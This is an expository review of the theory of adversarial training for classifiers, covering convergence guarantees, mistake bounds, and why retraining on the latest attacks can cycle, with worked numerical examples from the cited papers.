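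The same paper compares this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new input the label of the closest training example. Each example determines the label of all inputs closer to it than to any other example, even distant ones. In some settings, the nearest-neighbour classifier needs exponentially fewer examples for the same robustness. Neural networks fall between the two extremes, since training on one attack usually changes their answers well beyond a small ball, though the new answers aren't always correct. Gemini 2.5's repairs, for example, stopped most of the old injections but not those from a new search.

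### Cutting-set methods in engineering

Engineers used much the same loop before deep learning. In robust optimisation, they look for a design that satisfies its constraints under every condition in some set, such as every way a part might be slightly out of place. Mutapcic and Boyd (2009), in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, describe a method that finds the best design for a list of conditions, then uses a "pessimizing oracle", the equivalent of the attacker, to look for the conditions under which that design violates the constraints most. The method adds these conditions to the list and repeats both steps until the worst violation is no larger than a tolerance V.

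They prove that the method finishes under three assumptions:

- The oracle always finds the worst condition.
- All the designs that work under normal conditions lie within a ball of radius R.
- Moving the design by a distance s never changes a constraint by more than G × s, for some fixed G.

Suppose that the third design violated some condition by more than V. Every later design satisfies that condition, so it must be more than V/G away from the third. The ball argument then limits the number of rounds to (1 + 2RG/V)<sup>n</sup>, where n is the number of quantities that the engineer can adjust. (Mutapcic and Boyd print the formula without the 2, but the balls in their proof have a diameter of V/G, which gives the larger number.)

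This bound is also exponential, but in the number of adjustable quantities rather than the dimensions of the input. The method is much faster in practice, and Mutapcic and Boyd typically needed about ten rounds. In one example, they combined 40 antennas to receive signals from one direction and reject signals from most others, even if each antenna was up to 0.03 wavelengths out of place along either axis. Each antenna has two adjustable numbers, so n is at least 80, and the bound would be at least 10<sup>80</sup> rounds even if 2RG/V were only 9. The method found a very good design after 10 rounds and met its tolerance after 20.

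Several variations change the number of rounds or the computation each round takes. In a test problem with 50 variables and 100 constraints, Mutapcic and Boyd sped up convergence by penalising designs that moved far from the previous one. In another version, they started each optimisation from the previous solution instead of from scratch, which cut the total number of optimisation steps over 20 rounds from 622 to 124. When they kept only the 250 most violated conditions, progress was slower and more erratic, though the method still converged. An approximate oracle also slowed convergence, and it can end the process too early because it underestimates the worst violation.

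Ten rounds is encouraging, but these were convex problems, in which the optimisation step can reliably find the best design for the current list. Retraining a deep network is not guaranteed to find the best one, and the search for attacks is also approximate. *First-order algorithms for robust optimization problems via convex-concave saddle-point Lagrangian reformulation* (2021) describes methods that avoid very large optimisation problems by working on the designer's and the attacker's problems together. One of them needs at most on the order of 1/ε² iterations to reduce the violation to ε, so halving the tolerated violation roughly quadruples the limit. This is much better than an exponential bound, but it also relies on convexity.

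### Limits for infinitely many candidates

The majority vote can limit R without convexity. It extends to some infinite sets of candidates if we measure the set by its Littlestone dimension instead of counting its members. To define this dimension, suppose an opponent asks for the labels of inputs one at a time, choosing each input based on the answers so far. The dimension is the largest number of questions the opponent can ask such that every possible sequence of answers fits at least one candidate. Twenty questions have 2<sup>20</sup> possible sequences of answers, which is more than a million, so a set of a million candidates has a dimension of at most 19.

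To label an input, the learner divides the surviving candidates into those that label it 0 and those that label it 1, and chooses the label from the group with the larger Littlestone dimension. If that label is wrong, the dimension of the remaining candidates falls by at least one. If it did not fall, both groups would have the same dimension as the whole set. The opponent could then present this input first and continue with either group, which would make the dimension of the whole set one larger than it is.

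In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) apply this to a learner who doesn't know which changes the attacker can make. They prove that the number of successful attacks can't exceed the Littlestone dimension, whether or not the attacker is perfect. The proof assumes that one of the candidates withstands every attack, and that the learner sees each successful attack with its correct label. The limit is useful only if the dimension is finite.

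Montasser and colleagues' simplest algorithm is close to the batch form. It calls a perfect attacker to check the current model on each training example in turn. Whenever an attack succeeds, it stores the attack and updates the model, and it stops after a full pass without a success. With 10,000 training examples and a Littlestone dimension of 20, the bound is 200,000 calls to the attacker, of which at most 20 succeed. They also give an algorithm that can work with fewer training examples, but its bound on the number of calls is exponential in other measures of the candidates' complexity.

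The algorithm has to recheck every example because an update may break one that already passed. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022), in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, describe a case where this can't happen. The model is a rule that requires certain yes-or-no features to be present and others to be absent. The learner starts with the strictest possible rule, and each successful attack removes at least one requirement. Loosening the rule never breaks an example that has passed, so training on m examples with n features takes at most m + 2n calls. For 1,000 examples and 50 features, that is 1,100 calls, compared with 100,000 if the two terms were multiplied.

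Some very simple sets of candidates have an infinite Littlestone dimension. If the model is a threshold on a line, the opponent can always ask about the middle of the range in which the threshold might still lie. Each answer halves the range, so there is always another midpoint to ask about. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that this requires an attacker with infinite precision. They show that on a range of length 1, an attacker who can place inputs only to within 0.001 can force at most eight mistakes, and one who can place them to within 0.000001 can force at most 18. Real attackers have limited precision. For example, a pixel in an ordinary digital image has only 256 brightness levels. A large enough gap between the classes can also make the maximum number of mistakes finite.

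No learning method can avoid successful attacks altogether. For a set of a million thresholds, Montasser and colleagues construct a problem in which any learner suffers about ten successful attacks, about half the upper limit of 19. They choose the threat model at random from many possible ones, so the learner has to work out from the attacks which one applies. Even perfect knowledge of the unaltered data can't replace these attacks. For other sets of candidates, the best upper and lower limits are far apart, and the general lower limit grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the Littlestone dimension.

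A learner that knows the threat model can make fewer mistakes. *Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) proves that the best possible learner's worst-case number of mistakes then equals a modified Littlestone dimension, in which each question is an altered input that could have come from an original in either class. In this setting, the learner also sees the original input after each guess.

If the developer knows only that the true threat model is one of K possibilities, Ashkezari again uses a majority vote, with one learner for each possible threat model. Each time the majority is wrong, the developer removes the learners that voted with it, and once none are left, all of them return. If the learner with the right threat model would make at most L mistakes, the majority makes at most roughly (L + 1) log₂ K. With L = 10 and 1,000 possible threat models, that is about 110 mistakes. Doubling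 the number of possibilities would add only about 11, so moderate uncertainty about the threat model adds few mistakes, provided that the true one is among the possibilities.

### When the assumptions fail

The assumption that some candidate withstands every attack is doubtful for current networks. Without it, Montasser and colleagues can guarantee only a robust error of about twice the best candidate's, using a number of calls proportional to the square of the number of training examples. If the best candidate fails on half of the inputs under attack, the guarantee allows an error of 100%, which makes it useless. They can remove the factor of two, but then the bound on the number of calls grows exponentially with the number of examples.

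Practical attackers such as PGD are also imperfect. For these, Montasser and colleagues propose releasing the first model that survives enough attempts in a row. Suppose that at most 20 attacks can succeed, so the developer goes through at most 21 models. Suppose also that the developer wants to be 95% sure that the attacker succeeds on fewer than 1% of new inputs. A model can then be released once it survives 604 attempts in a row, each on a fresh input. A model that fails 1% of the time has only a 0.99<sup>604</sup>, or about 0.23%, chance of surviving that many, and across 21 models these chances add up to less than 5%. The process takes at most about 12,700 attempts. However, the guarantee covers only the attacker used in training, and only if that attacker doesn't adapt.

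If the developer's search covers too small a region, robustness can be impossible however many rounds the developer runs. Gourdeau and colleagues prove this using strings of bits as inputs. Suppose the true rule gives label 1 when the first few bits are all 1, but the learner doesn't know whether the rule checks three bits or four. Every training example is a string of zeros. The developer's search flips up to two bits, but the real attacker can flip three.

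Both rules give the label 0 to every string within two flips of a string of zeros, so the learner can never use the search to find out which rule is true. The attacker can flip the first three bits, producing a string on which the rules disagree. Gourdeau and colleagues count a model as wrong if it disagrees with the true label of the altered input, which may differ from the original's. If the two rules are equally likely, any learner has an expected robust error of at least one half, even with unlimited examples and searches.

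## When can convergence be proved?

Any proof that adversarial training converges has to deal with the inner maximisation, which nobody can solve exactly for an ordinary deep network. For a linear model, a short formula gives the strongest attack. For non-linear models, some papers restrict the attacker so that the loss has only one peak. Others judge the model only by the attacks that a particular algorithm finds, instead of by the true maximum. Their theorems concern the per-step form of adversarial training.

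### Linear models

Charles and colleagues prove that taking gradient steps on the newest attacks avoids the exponential lower bound on the number of rounds. Their proof uses an exact formula for the robust loss.

A linear classifier with weights w gives each input x a score ⟨w, x⟩, the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. It predicts the label 1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. If the true label is y, the loss is f(−y⟨w, x⟩) for some increasing function f. In logistic regression, f(u) = ln(1 + e<sup>u</sup>).

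An attacker who adds δ to the input raises the number inside f by −y⟨w, δ⟩. If δ has length at most α, this increase can't exceed α‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The attacker achieves the full increase by moving the input straight towards the boundary. Because f is increasing, the worst-case loss is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\alpha} f\bigl(-y\langle w, x+\delta\rangle\bigr) = f\bigl(-y\langle w,x\rangle + \alpha\|w\|\bigr)$$

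For example, let w = (3, 4), x = (1, 1), y = 1 and α = 0.5. The score is 7 and ‖w‖ is 5, so the best attack lowers the score by 2.5. It moves the input to (0.7, 0.6), where the score is 4.5.

The formula also shows that the problem is convex if f is convex, as it is in logistic regression. The term −y⟨w, x⟩ is linear in w, and the length ‖w‖ is convex because the midpoint of two vectors is never longer than the average of their lengths. Their sum is therefore convex, and it stays convex after applying the increasing convex function f and averaging over the training examples. The min-max problem is therefore an ordinary minimisation with no poor local minima. The best attack is also unique unless w is zero, so the gradient on the attacked examples is the true gradient of the robust loss, and the flaw in Mądry and colleagues' use of Danskin's theorem does not matter here.

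The robust loss has a kink at w = 0, and standard theory for convex functions with kinks would guarantee only that it falls in proportion to 1/√t after t steps. Charles and colleagues show that w soon moves away from zero and stays away. For logistic regression with a small enough constant step size η, they obtain

$$L_{\text{rob}}(w_t) \le \frac{1}{t} + \frac{1}{\eta\,(t-1)}\left(\frac{1}{4} + \frac{\ln^2 t}{(\gamma-\alpha)^2}\right)$$

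where γ is the largest possible margin and no training point is longer than 1. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, η can be about 0.235. The bound is then 0.144 after 10,000 steps, 0.023 after 100,000 and 0.0032 after a million.

If the average robust loss over n training points is below (ln 2)/n, the margin is at least α. Otherwise, an attack could push some point across the boundary, which would raise that point's loss above ln 2 and the average above (ln 2)/n, even if all the other losses were zero. For 100 points, the threshold is 0.0069, and the bound falls below it after about 410,000 steps. The number of steps grows only polynomially with n and 1/(γ − α). Charles and colleagues prove a similar result for updates on one random example at a time. In their experiments on two small datasets, both methods reached a margin of α quickly.

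A simpler algorithm in the same paper shows why the number of dimensions doesn't matter. It updates the model only when an attack succeeds, by adding y(x + δ) to w. Each update moves w by at least γ − α in the ideal direction, but adds at most (1 + α)² to its squared length. After T updates, w extends at least T(γ − α) in the ideal direction and is at most √T(1 + α) long. A vector can't extend further in any direction than its own length, so

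$$T \le \left(\frac{1+\alpha}{\gamma-\alpha}\right)^2$$

With γ = 1, there can be at most 9 successful attacks for α = 0.5 and 361 for α = 0.9, in any number of dimensions.

Ordinary gradient descent also approaches the largest margin on such data, but it can be extremely slow. Suppose that the only training point is (1, 0) with label 1, and that w starts at (0, 10). Ordinary updates never change the second component of w, and the first grows only like ln t. A margin of 0.9 requires a first component of 20.6, which takes about 930 million steps of size 1. If each step instead uses the worst attack of size 0.9, the updates also shrink the second component, and the margin passes 0.9 after 13 steps. (Charles and colleagues print a lower bound of exp(c/(1 − α)) steps for ordinary training from (0, c), which is too large for this example. The correct figure is roughly exp(cα/√(1 − α²)), which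 is still exponential in c.)

Ordinary training is just as slow in a small non-linear network. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) study a network of two ReLU neurons (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged) trained on two points, −1 and 1. The boundary approaches 0, the best position, but for almost every starting point its distance from 0 after t steps shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t. A distance of 0.1 after 1,000 steps would still be 0.05 after a million and 0.025 after a trillion.

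For linear models, adversarial training provably converges in two of the senses above: the robust loss approaches its minimum of zero (sense 2), and eventually no attack of size α succeeds on the training points (sense 3). The least realistic assumption is that some linear classifier has a margin greater than α, which is true of few realistic image or text problems.

### Large steps

The parameter vector w doesn't converge, because once every attack fails, making w longer always lowers the loss further. Only its direction can converge. According to *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026), Li and colleagues gave the first proof that the direction converges in 2020, but it required step sizes that shrink exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. Feng and Paudice prove that the direction converges for any constant step size.

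Their attacker can change every coordinate by up to α, as in the usual attacks on pixels, so the closed form uses ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of w's coordinates, instead of ‖w‖. If some classifier withstands all these attacks, the direction of w converges to the one with the largest margin under attack. After t steps, the remaining error is of order (ln ln t)/(ln t), which is about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion. They also give an example in which convergence is no faster than this. The robust loss falls much faster, roughly in proportion to 1/t.

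That rate contains a constant that depends on the dataset and can be enormous. For any number of steps T above a small minimum, Feng and Paudice construct a dataset on which the robust loss is still above a fixed level after T steps, whatever constant step size the developer chooses. The dataset is a single training example with one large coordinate, which is enough to classify it robustly, and a huge number of tiny coordinates, which the attacker can reverse. The weights on the tiny coordinates should be zero, but every step overshoots, so they keep changing sign. Each of these weights adds a little to α‖w‖₁, and together they outweigh the progress on the large coordinate.

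The construction needs 16T⁴ tiny coordinates, or 1.6 billion for T = 100, so real data are unlikely to look like this. But the construction does rule out a single convergence rate for all datasets. On the same example, the robust loss keeps rising from time to time, however long training continues. By contrast, in ordinary logistic regression the loss eventually falls at every step, and a well-chosen large step size can speed up convergence from about 1/T to 1/T². A rise in the robust loss therefore doesn't by itself show that training has stopped converging.

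Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, finds a related problem in linear regression, where the model predicts a number and each step uses a fresh example. Without an attacker or noise in the data, a small enough constant step size moves the model steadily towards the best one. With an attacker, no constant step size guarantees this. The closed form suggests why. At the best ordinary model every error is zero, so the updates vanish, but an attack of size α adds α‖w‖ to every error. Sabelli's results hold for data with a bell-shaped distribution in very many dimensions, and describe the loss on that distribution, not on a fixed training set. (Statisticians use "converge" for something else again. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) proves that the best robust classifier for a sample approaches the best one for the distribution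 as the sample grows.)

Feng and Paudice also trained four kinds of neural network on CIFAR-10 and measured the sharpness of the loss, which is its greatest curvature around the current parameters. In ordinary training with step size η, sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and hovers there. In adversarial training, it rose at first, then oscillated and drifted downwards. Random changes to the pictures did not have this effect, so the effect seems to come from the attacks. Feng and Paudice prove a similar drop only for an example with two parameters.

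### Attackers with a single peak to find

A neural network's loss is usually not convex in the parameters, and an attacker may face many peaks. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, remove all but one by changing the threat model. Their attacker has no fixed limit, but pays for moving an input from z₀ to z, and maximises

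$$L(\theta, z) - \lambda\, c(z, z_0)$$

where c is the cost of the move, such as half the squared distance, and λ sets the price. This is equivalent to an attacker who reshapes the whole data distribution and pays for the average cost of the moves. Such an attacker can move some inputs a long way and leave others alone.

Suppose the slope of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most H per unit of distance. Along any line, the loss then curves upwards by at most H, while the penalty term curves downwards by λ. If λ is greater than H, their sum curves downwards everywhere, so it has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly.

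A large λ also makes the attacks small, because at the peak the slope of the loss equals λ times the distance moved. If H is 10 and the slope never exceeds 3, the guarantee requires λ to be more than 10, so no attack moves an input by more than 0.3. An attack of size 1 would need λ to be 3 or less, which is too low for the guarantee. Sinha and colleagues therefore promise only small to moderate robustness.

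When λ is high enough, training provably approaches a stationary point of the penalised robust loss, which is convergence in sense 2. The squared size of the gradient, averaged over T steps, falls in proportion to 1/√T, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many steps. This is the standard rate for ordinary non-convex training. If the attacker finds the peak only approximately, the gradient stops shrinking at a level that depends on the attacker's error.

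The assumption most likely to fail is that H exists and is small. In a ReLU network the slope can jump, so no finite H works. Finding the attacker's maximum in such a network is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth alternatives to ReLU. With these, their method takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial training.

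Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, keep the usual limit of ε on each pixel, and simply assume that the loss has a single peak within it. They also introduce a measure of how close an attack is to the peak, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). For an original picture x⁰ and an attacked picture x̂, it is

$$c(\hat{x}) = \max_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\,\langle x-\hat{x},\, \nabla_x L\rangle = \varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_1 - \langle \hat{x}-x^0,\, \nabla_x L\rangle$$

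where 𝒳 is the set of allowed pictures and the gradient is taken at x̂. FOSC estimates how much more the attacker could raise the loss if its slope stayed the same all the way to the best allowed picture. Suppose that ε is 8 and that brightening a pixel raises the loss by 0.01 per unit. The pixel contributes nothing if the attack has already brightened it by 8, 0.03 if it has brightened it by 5, and 0.16 if it has darkened it by 8. The measure is the sum over all pixels. A value of zero means that no small change helps to first order, though a higher peak may exist elsewhere.

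If every training attack has a FOSC of at most δ, the theorem guarantees

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla L_{\text{rob}}(\theta_t)\|^2 \le 4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{M\Delta}{T}} + \frac{2K^2\delta}{\mu}$$

Here σ measures the noise from training on small batches, Δ is how far the initial robust loss is above its minimum, and M and K measure how quickly the gradients change. μ is the smallest downward curvature of the loss around its peak. The first term shrinks as training continues, but the second does not. This helps explain why strong attacks matter late in training, when the first term is small and only better attacks can bring the model closer to a stationary point.

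The theorem does not explain why strong attacks can do harm early in training, so Wang and colleagues rely on experiments with a small CIFAR-10 network trained for 120 epochs. At epoch 10, PGD found attacks with much lower FOSC than at epochs 60 and 100, so the network was training on nearly the strongest possible attacks before it had learned much. Replacing PGD with a one-step attack for the first 20 epochs made the final network more robust. Wang and colleagues suspect that very hard examples at the start make it harder for the network to learn useful features.

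Their training method therefore sets a FOSC threshold that falls from 0.5 to 0 over the first 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, and stops the attack on each picture once it is strong enough for that stage. On a large network, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 48.7%, compared with 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' training. The gain was much smaller under C&W, one of the strongest attacks at the time, with 47.3% against 46.8%. The theorem uses the same δ for the whole run, so it does not prove that the schedule helps.

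The proof's least plausible assumption is that the loss curves downwards throughout the allowed range, and so has a single peak. Mądry and colleagues found far-apart peaks with PGD, which contradicts this assumption.

### Very wide networks

*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) proves convergence for extremely wide networks under any attack algorithm, including PGD, without assuming anything about the peaks of the loss. In such a network, each parameter has to move only slightly to change the output, so the output stays almost linear in the parameters throughout training. The loss on any given attacked input is then almost convex in the parameters, as in logistic regression. The attacked inputs change at every step, but the proof handles this by treating training as online learning, where an opponent can choose a new loss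 each round.

For a deep ReLU network with H hidden layers, the theorem requires a width of order

$$\frac{R^9H^{16}}{\tau^7}$$

and at least the square of the input dimension. R limits how far the parameters may move from their starting values. After a number of steps of order R²H²/τ², at least one of the models along the way has a loss against the training attack no more than τ above the best robust loss within that range. Halving τ multiplies the required width by 128, and doubling the number of layers multiplies it by 65,536. Even if we set R and the unstated constant to 1, a network with four such layers and τ = 0.1 would need about 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> neurons per layer.

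For networks with one hidden layer and smooth neurons, the required width is only of order R⁴/τ². Gao and colleagues also prove that, under further assumptions, a robust model exists close to the starting parameters, so the loss against the training attack becomes small in absolute terms. But the range R needed to include such a model can grow exponentially with the input dimension, which makes these widths unrealistic too.

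Robustness needs larger networks in principle. Gao and colleagues measure a network's capacity by its VC dimension, the largest number of points it can label in every possible way by changing its parameters. Fitting any n points in d dimensions takes a VC dimension of at most order n ln n, but fitting them so that no small attack works takes at least order nd. For CIFAR-10 pictures, d is 3,072. This result is consistent with the failure of Mądry and colleagues' very small networks.

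The guarantee is a form of sense 3, since it covers only the attack used in training. The theorem even allows an "attack" that leaves every input unchanged, in which case the guarantee covers only ordinary training. The guarantee can also hold when catastrophic overfitting occurs.

### Attackers as fixed algorithms

*Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries* (Fiez, Jin and colleagues, 2021) also replaces the true maximum with what an attacker can compute, but doesn't require a wide network. The attacker runs each of a fixed set of algorithms from scratch against the current model and uses the best result. The developer's loss then depends only on the model, so the two-player problem becomes a minimisation.

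The gradient of this loss has two parts. One measures how the loss on the current attack changes with the parameters, and the other measures how the algorithm's attack changes with them. Standard adversarial training holds the attack fixed, which leaves out the second part. Leaving it out is correct if the attack is the unique true maximum, but not if the attack stops short of it. Fiez and colleagues include both parts, which takes at most twice the computation of evaluating the loss alone.

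They prove that this procedure finds a model very close to a point with a gradient no larger than τ in at most order 1/τ⁴ steps. This matches the rate proved by Sinha and colleagues, at which the squared gradient falls like 1/√T over T steps. If the attack algorithms involve no randomness, a different update needs only order 1/τ³ gradient computations, so halving τ multiplies the number of computations by 8 instead of 16. With either update, a measure of the loss falls almost steadily, so the procedure can't cycle.

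The theorem requires the attack to change smoothly with the model's parameters. An attack that takes K steps of plain gradient ascent meets this condition, but in general the bound on its sensitivity to the parameters grows exponentially with K. If each step can multiply a small difference by 1.5, the sensitivity is at most about 58 after 10 steps and 11 million after 40. The number of training steps in the guarantee grows with this bound. If the loss is concave in the attacker's variable, the bound grows only in proportion to K.

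Standard PGD fails the smoothness condition because it uses a projection step and the sign of the gradient, which can flip after a tiny change in the parameters. Fiez and colleagues therefore tested their method on MNIST with ten steps of plain gradient ascent. Including the second part of the gradient made the network more robust than standard adversarial training did, both to that attack and to versions with other settings. The measured gradients did not grow exponentially with the number of attack steps, so the bound is probably pessimistic for this network.

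### The guarantees compared

None of the rates in the table applies to the success of fresh attackers on new inputs (sense 4). τ is the remaining error in the third column, and the first two rates for the loss omit logarithmic factors.

| Source | Model and attacker | What converges | Rate | Assumption most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues | Linear; exact attack of limited length | Robust loss (sense 2); attacks on training points fail (sense 3) | 1/t for the loss; polynomially many steps for the margin | A linear classifier withstands every attack |
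| Feng and Paudice | Linear; exact attack on every coordinate; any constant step size | Robust loss (sense 2); direction of the parameters (sense 1 in part) | 1/t for the loss; (ln ln t)/(ln t) for the direction | As above; the constants can be enormous |
| Sinha and colleagues | Smooth network; attacker pays for distance | Gradient of the penalised loss (sense 2) | 1/τ⁴ steps | The loss curves gently enough for useful attack sizes |
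| Wang and colleagues | Smooth network; attacks of limited FOSC | Gradient of the robust loss, down to a fixed error (sense 2) | 1/τ⁴ steps | The attacker faces a single peak |
| Gao and colleagues | Extremely wide network; any fixed attack algorithm | Loss against the training attack (sense 3) | 1/τ² steps | The network is wide enough |
| Fiez and colleagues | Any smooth loss; fixed smooth algorithms | Gradient of the loss against those algorithms (sense 2) | 1/τ⁴ steps, or 1/τ³ without randomness | The attack changes smoothly with the model |

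## Can retraining on the latest attacks go round in circles?

Charles and colleagues proved that adversarial training converges for linear models when the developer takes gradient steps on the newest attacks. If the developer instead discards the older attacks and refits the model completely to the newest ones, each refit can undo the previous repair. This can happen even if the model is linear and the attacker always finds the strongest attack.

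Game theorists call this procedure alternating best responses. The attacker chooses a change for every input, the developer chooses a model, and the attacker's payoff is the model's loss on the changed inputs. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. A best response is the optimal choice against the opponent's latest choice. If both players stop changing their choices, they have reached an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing alone. But the players may never reach an equilibrium, even if one exists.

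### A weight that keeps changing sign

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, prove that this happens in a simple game. Each input has a label y, either 1 or −1, and a list of numerical features. Feature i has a mean of μ<sub>i</sub> in class 1 and −μ<sub>i</sub> in class −1, and the features are independent of one another within each class. The model is a linear classifier with one weight per feature. The developer minimises the soft-margin loss

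$$\operatorname{average}\,\max\bigl(0,\;1-y\langle w,x\rangle\bigr)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

The first term penalises inputs that are on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The second, a regularisation term, keeps the weights small.

The attacker can shift every feature by up to ε, and the strongest attack shifts each one by the full ε against the sign of its weight. It shifts every input in a class the same way. If a feature's mean is smaller than ε, the attack pushes the mean past zero, so the feature points to the wrong class.

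Suppose a feature has a mean of 0.1 in class 1 and ε is 0.3. If the feature's weight is positive, the attack moves the mean to −0.2, and refitting makes the weight negative. The next attack moves the mean from 0.1 to 0.4, and refitting makes the weight positive again.

The exact weights are easy to find if this is the only feature, it always equals its mean, and λ is 1. If the attack moves the feature's value in class 1 to m, the loss is 1 − wm + w²/2, which is smallest when w = m. A model trained on unaltered data therefore has a weight of 0.1. With repeated retraining on the latest attack, the weight then alternates between −0.2 and 0.4 forever. The model misclassifies every unaltered input when the weight is −0.2, and when it is 0.4, the model classifies those inputs correctly but misclassifies every attacked input.

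Balcan and colleagues prove the general rule behind this example: if the weight on such a weak feature is positive in one round, it is zero or negative in the next, and the reverse. Two consecutive models therefore differ by at least the length of the weight vector on the weak features. To show that the model never settles, they also have to show that it keeps relying on weak features. They prove this for data with one strong feature, which equals the label with probability p, and many weak ones. The theorem has three main conditions:

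- The attack budget ε is more than twice the mean of every weak feature.
- The variances of the weak features are bounded.
- The number of weak features and the regularisation strength λ are both large enough.

The paper's inequality can require many weak features. If the strong feature is right 70% of the time, the weak features have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, and λ is 10, it requires about 9,700 of them. With ε = 0.3, it then guarantees only that about 0.03% of the squared weight is on the weak features. This rules out convergence, but it doesn't show that the swings are large or harmful.

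The experiments show more damage. In the first, Balcan and colleagues used 2,000 weak features, each with a mean and standard deviation of 0.01, a strong feature that was right 70% of the time, and a budget of 0.02. The weights kept fluctuating over 50 rounds of adversarial training. The model classified 100% of unaltered test inputs correctly, but its robust accuracy was 0%. The sum of the weak features explains both figures. In class 1 it has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of about 0.45, so it identifies the class almost perfectly, but the attack can move its mean to −20. The budget is exactly twice the weak features' mean and λ is only 0.01, so these settings don't meet the theorem's conditions, and the problem is evidently not confined to the cases the proof covers.

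The second experiment trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 64/255. Each round included five gradient steps on the latest attacks. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was about 20%, compared with about 80% for a method that accounts for the attacker's reaction in advance.

### The equilibrium that retraining misses

The game has an equilibrium, but to reach it the attacker must shift the feature by less than the maximum. In the example with one feature, the attacker shifts it from 0.1 to exactly 0 instead of all the way to −0.2. The feature then contains no information about the class, so the developer's best weight is zero. When the weight is zero, no change to the feature affects the loss, so the attacker has no reason to choose a different shift.

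The same construction works with any number of features. The attacker shifts each weak feature by its mean and each strong one by the full ε, and the developer fits a model to the result. Balcan and colleagues prove that all equilibria have the same model, which gives zero weight to weak features. They call this model robust, but it may not be accurate. If every feature is weak, the model's weights are all zero and it can't tell the classes apart.

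Alternating best responses do not reach this equilibrium because the attacker always uses full strength. The attacker makes the full shift to −0.2 if the weight is even slightly above zero, or to 0.4 if it is slightly below. The developer then refits the model as if the attack were fixed, but the attack reverses as soon as the weight changes sign.

For a linear model, the developer can avoid this by putting the formula for the strongest attack directly into the loss:

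$$\operatorname{average}\,\max\bigl(0,\;1-y\langle w,x\rangle+\varepsilon\|w\|_1\bigr)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

In the example, ‖w‖₁ is just |w|, so the loss becomes 1 − 0.1w + 0.3|w| + w²/2. From zero, the loss initially rises at a rate of 0.2 if the weight increases and 0.4 if it decreases, so the minimum is at zero. Balcan and colleagues prove that minimising this loss always gives zero weight to weak features. In their synthetic experiment, the resulting model reached 70% accuracy both with and without attacks, the most the strong feature allows. On MNIST with changes of up to 96/255, robust accuracy was about 50%, compared with 0% for the alternating method. At 128/255, both methods fell to 0%.

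### Attackers who attack only when it pays

Balcan and colleagues' attacker shifts inputs even when doing so can't change the model's answer. In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) study an attacker who incurs a small penalty, either for each input moved or for the distance moved. This attacker moves only inputs close enough to the boundary that the gain from changing the model's answer outweighs the penalty. Pinot and colleagues prove that the game then has no equilibrium between a single model and a single attack.

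Suppose the model labels everything to the right of zero as class 1. The attacker moves the class 1 inputs just to the right of zero over to the left. Only class −1 inputs remain in that strip, so the developer's best response is to relabel it as class −1. This changes the boundary, so the old attack is no longer the best one.

If the attacker faces no penalty for altering inputs, it loses nothing by pushing every input towards the boundary. Suppose the two classes have bell-shaped distributions whose means are further than ε from the boundary. The attack then moves both curves inwards by the same amount, so they still cross at the same point and the developer has no reason to move the boundary. Pinot and colleagues regard this equilibrium as an artefact of assuming an unrealistic attacker, who would have to alter every image that a car's camera might see.

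They conclude that adversarial training will never achieve a perfect defence, because a new optimal attack always exists after retraining, but the theorem supports a narrower conclusion. One model may still have the lowest robust loss, but it can't be the best response to the strongest attack against it, so a developer who found it and then refitted fully to that attack would move away from it.

### Choosing a model at random

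An equilibrium can return if the players can randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors, where any fixed choice loses to another. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. Half the inputs are in class −1, all at 0. The other half are in class 1, split evenly between the points −1 and 1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. The developer has two models. The left model assigns class 1 to everything below −½, and the right model does so for everything above ½.

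Each model is wrong on a quarter of the inputs without an attack and on all of them with one. The left model, for example, already gets the inputs at 1 wrong, and the attacker makes it get the rest wrong by moving the inputs at 0 to −1 and those at −1 to 0. The developer could switch to the right model, which correctly classifies the inputs that moved from 0 to −1, but the attacker would then move them to 1, and the two sides would go round in circles.

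Now suppose that the developer flips a coin for each input to decide which model to use. The attacker has to send each input at 0 one way or the other, and the move works only half the time, so the error falls from 100% to 75%. If the attacker always moved these inputs to the right, the developer could use only the left model and cut the error to 50%. The attacker therefore flips a coin too. Neither side can now do better by changing alone, which makes this a mixed equilibrium, one with random choices. (A model that always answers −1 would have an error of only 50%, so the coin flip is optimal only for a developer restricted to these two models.)

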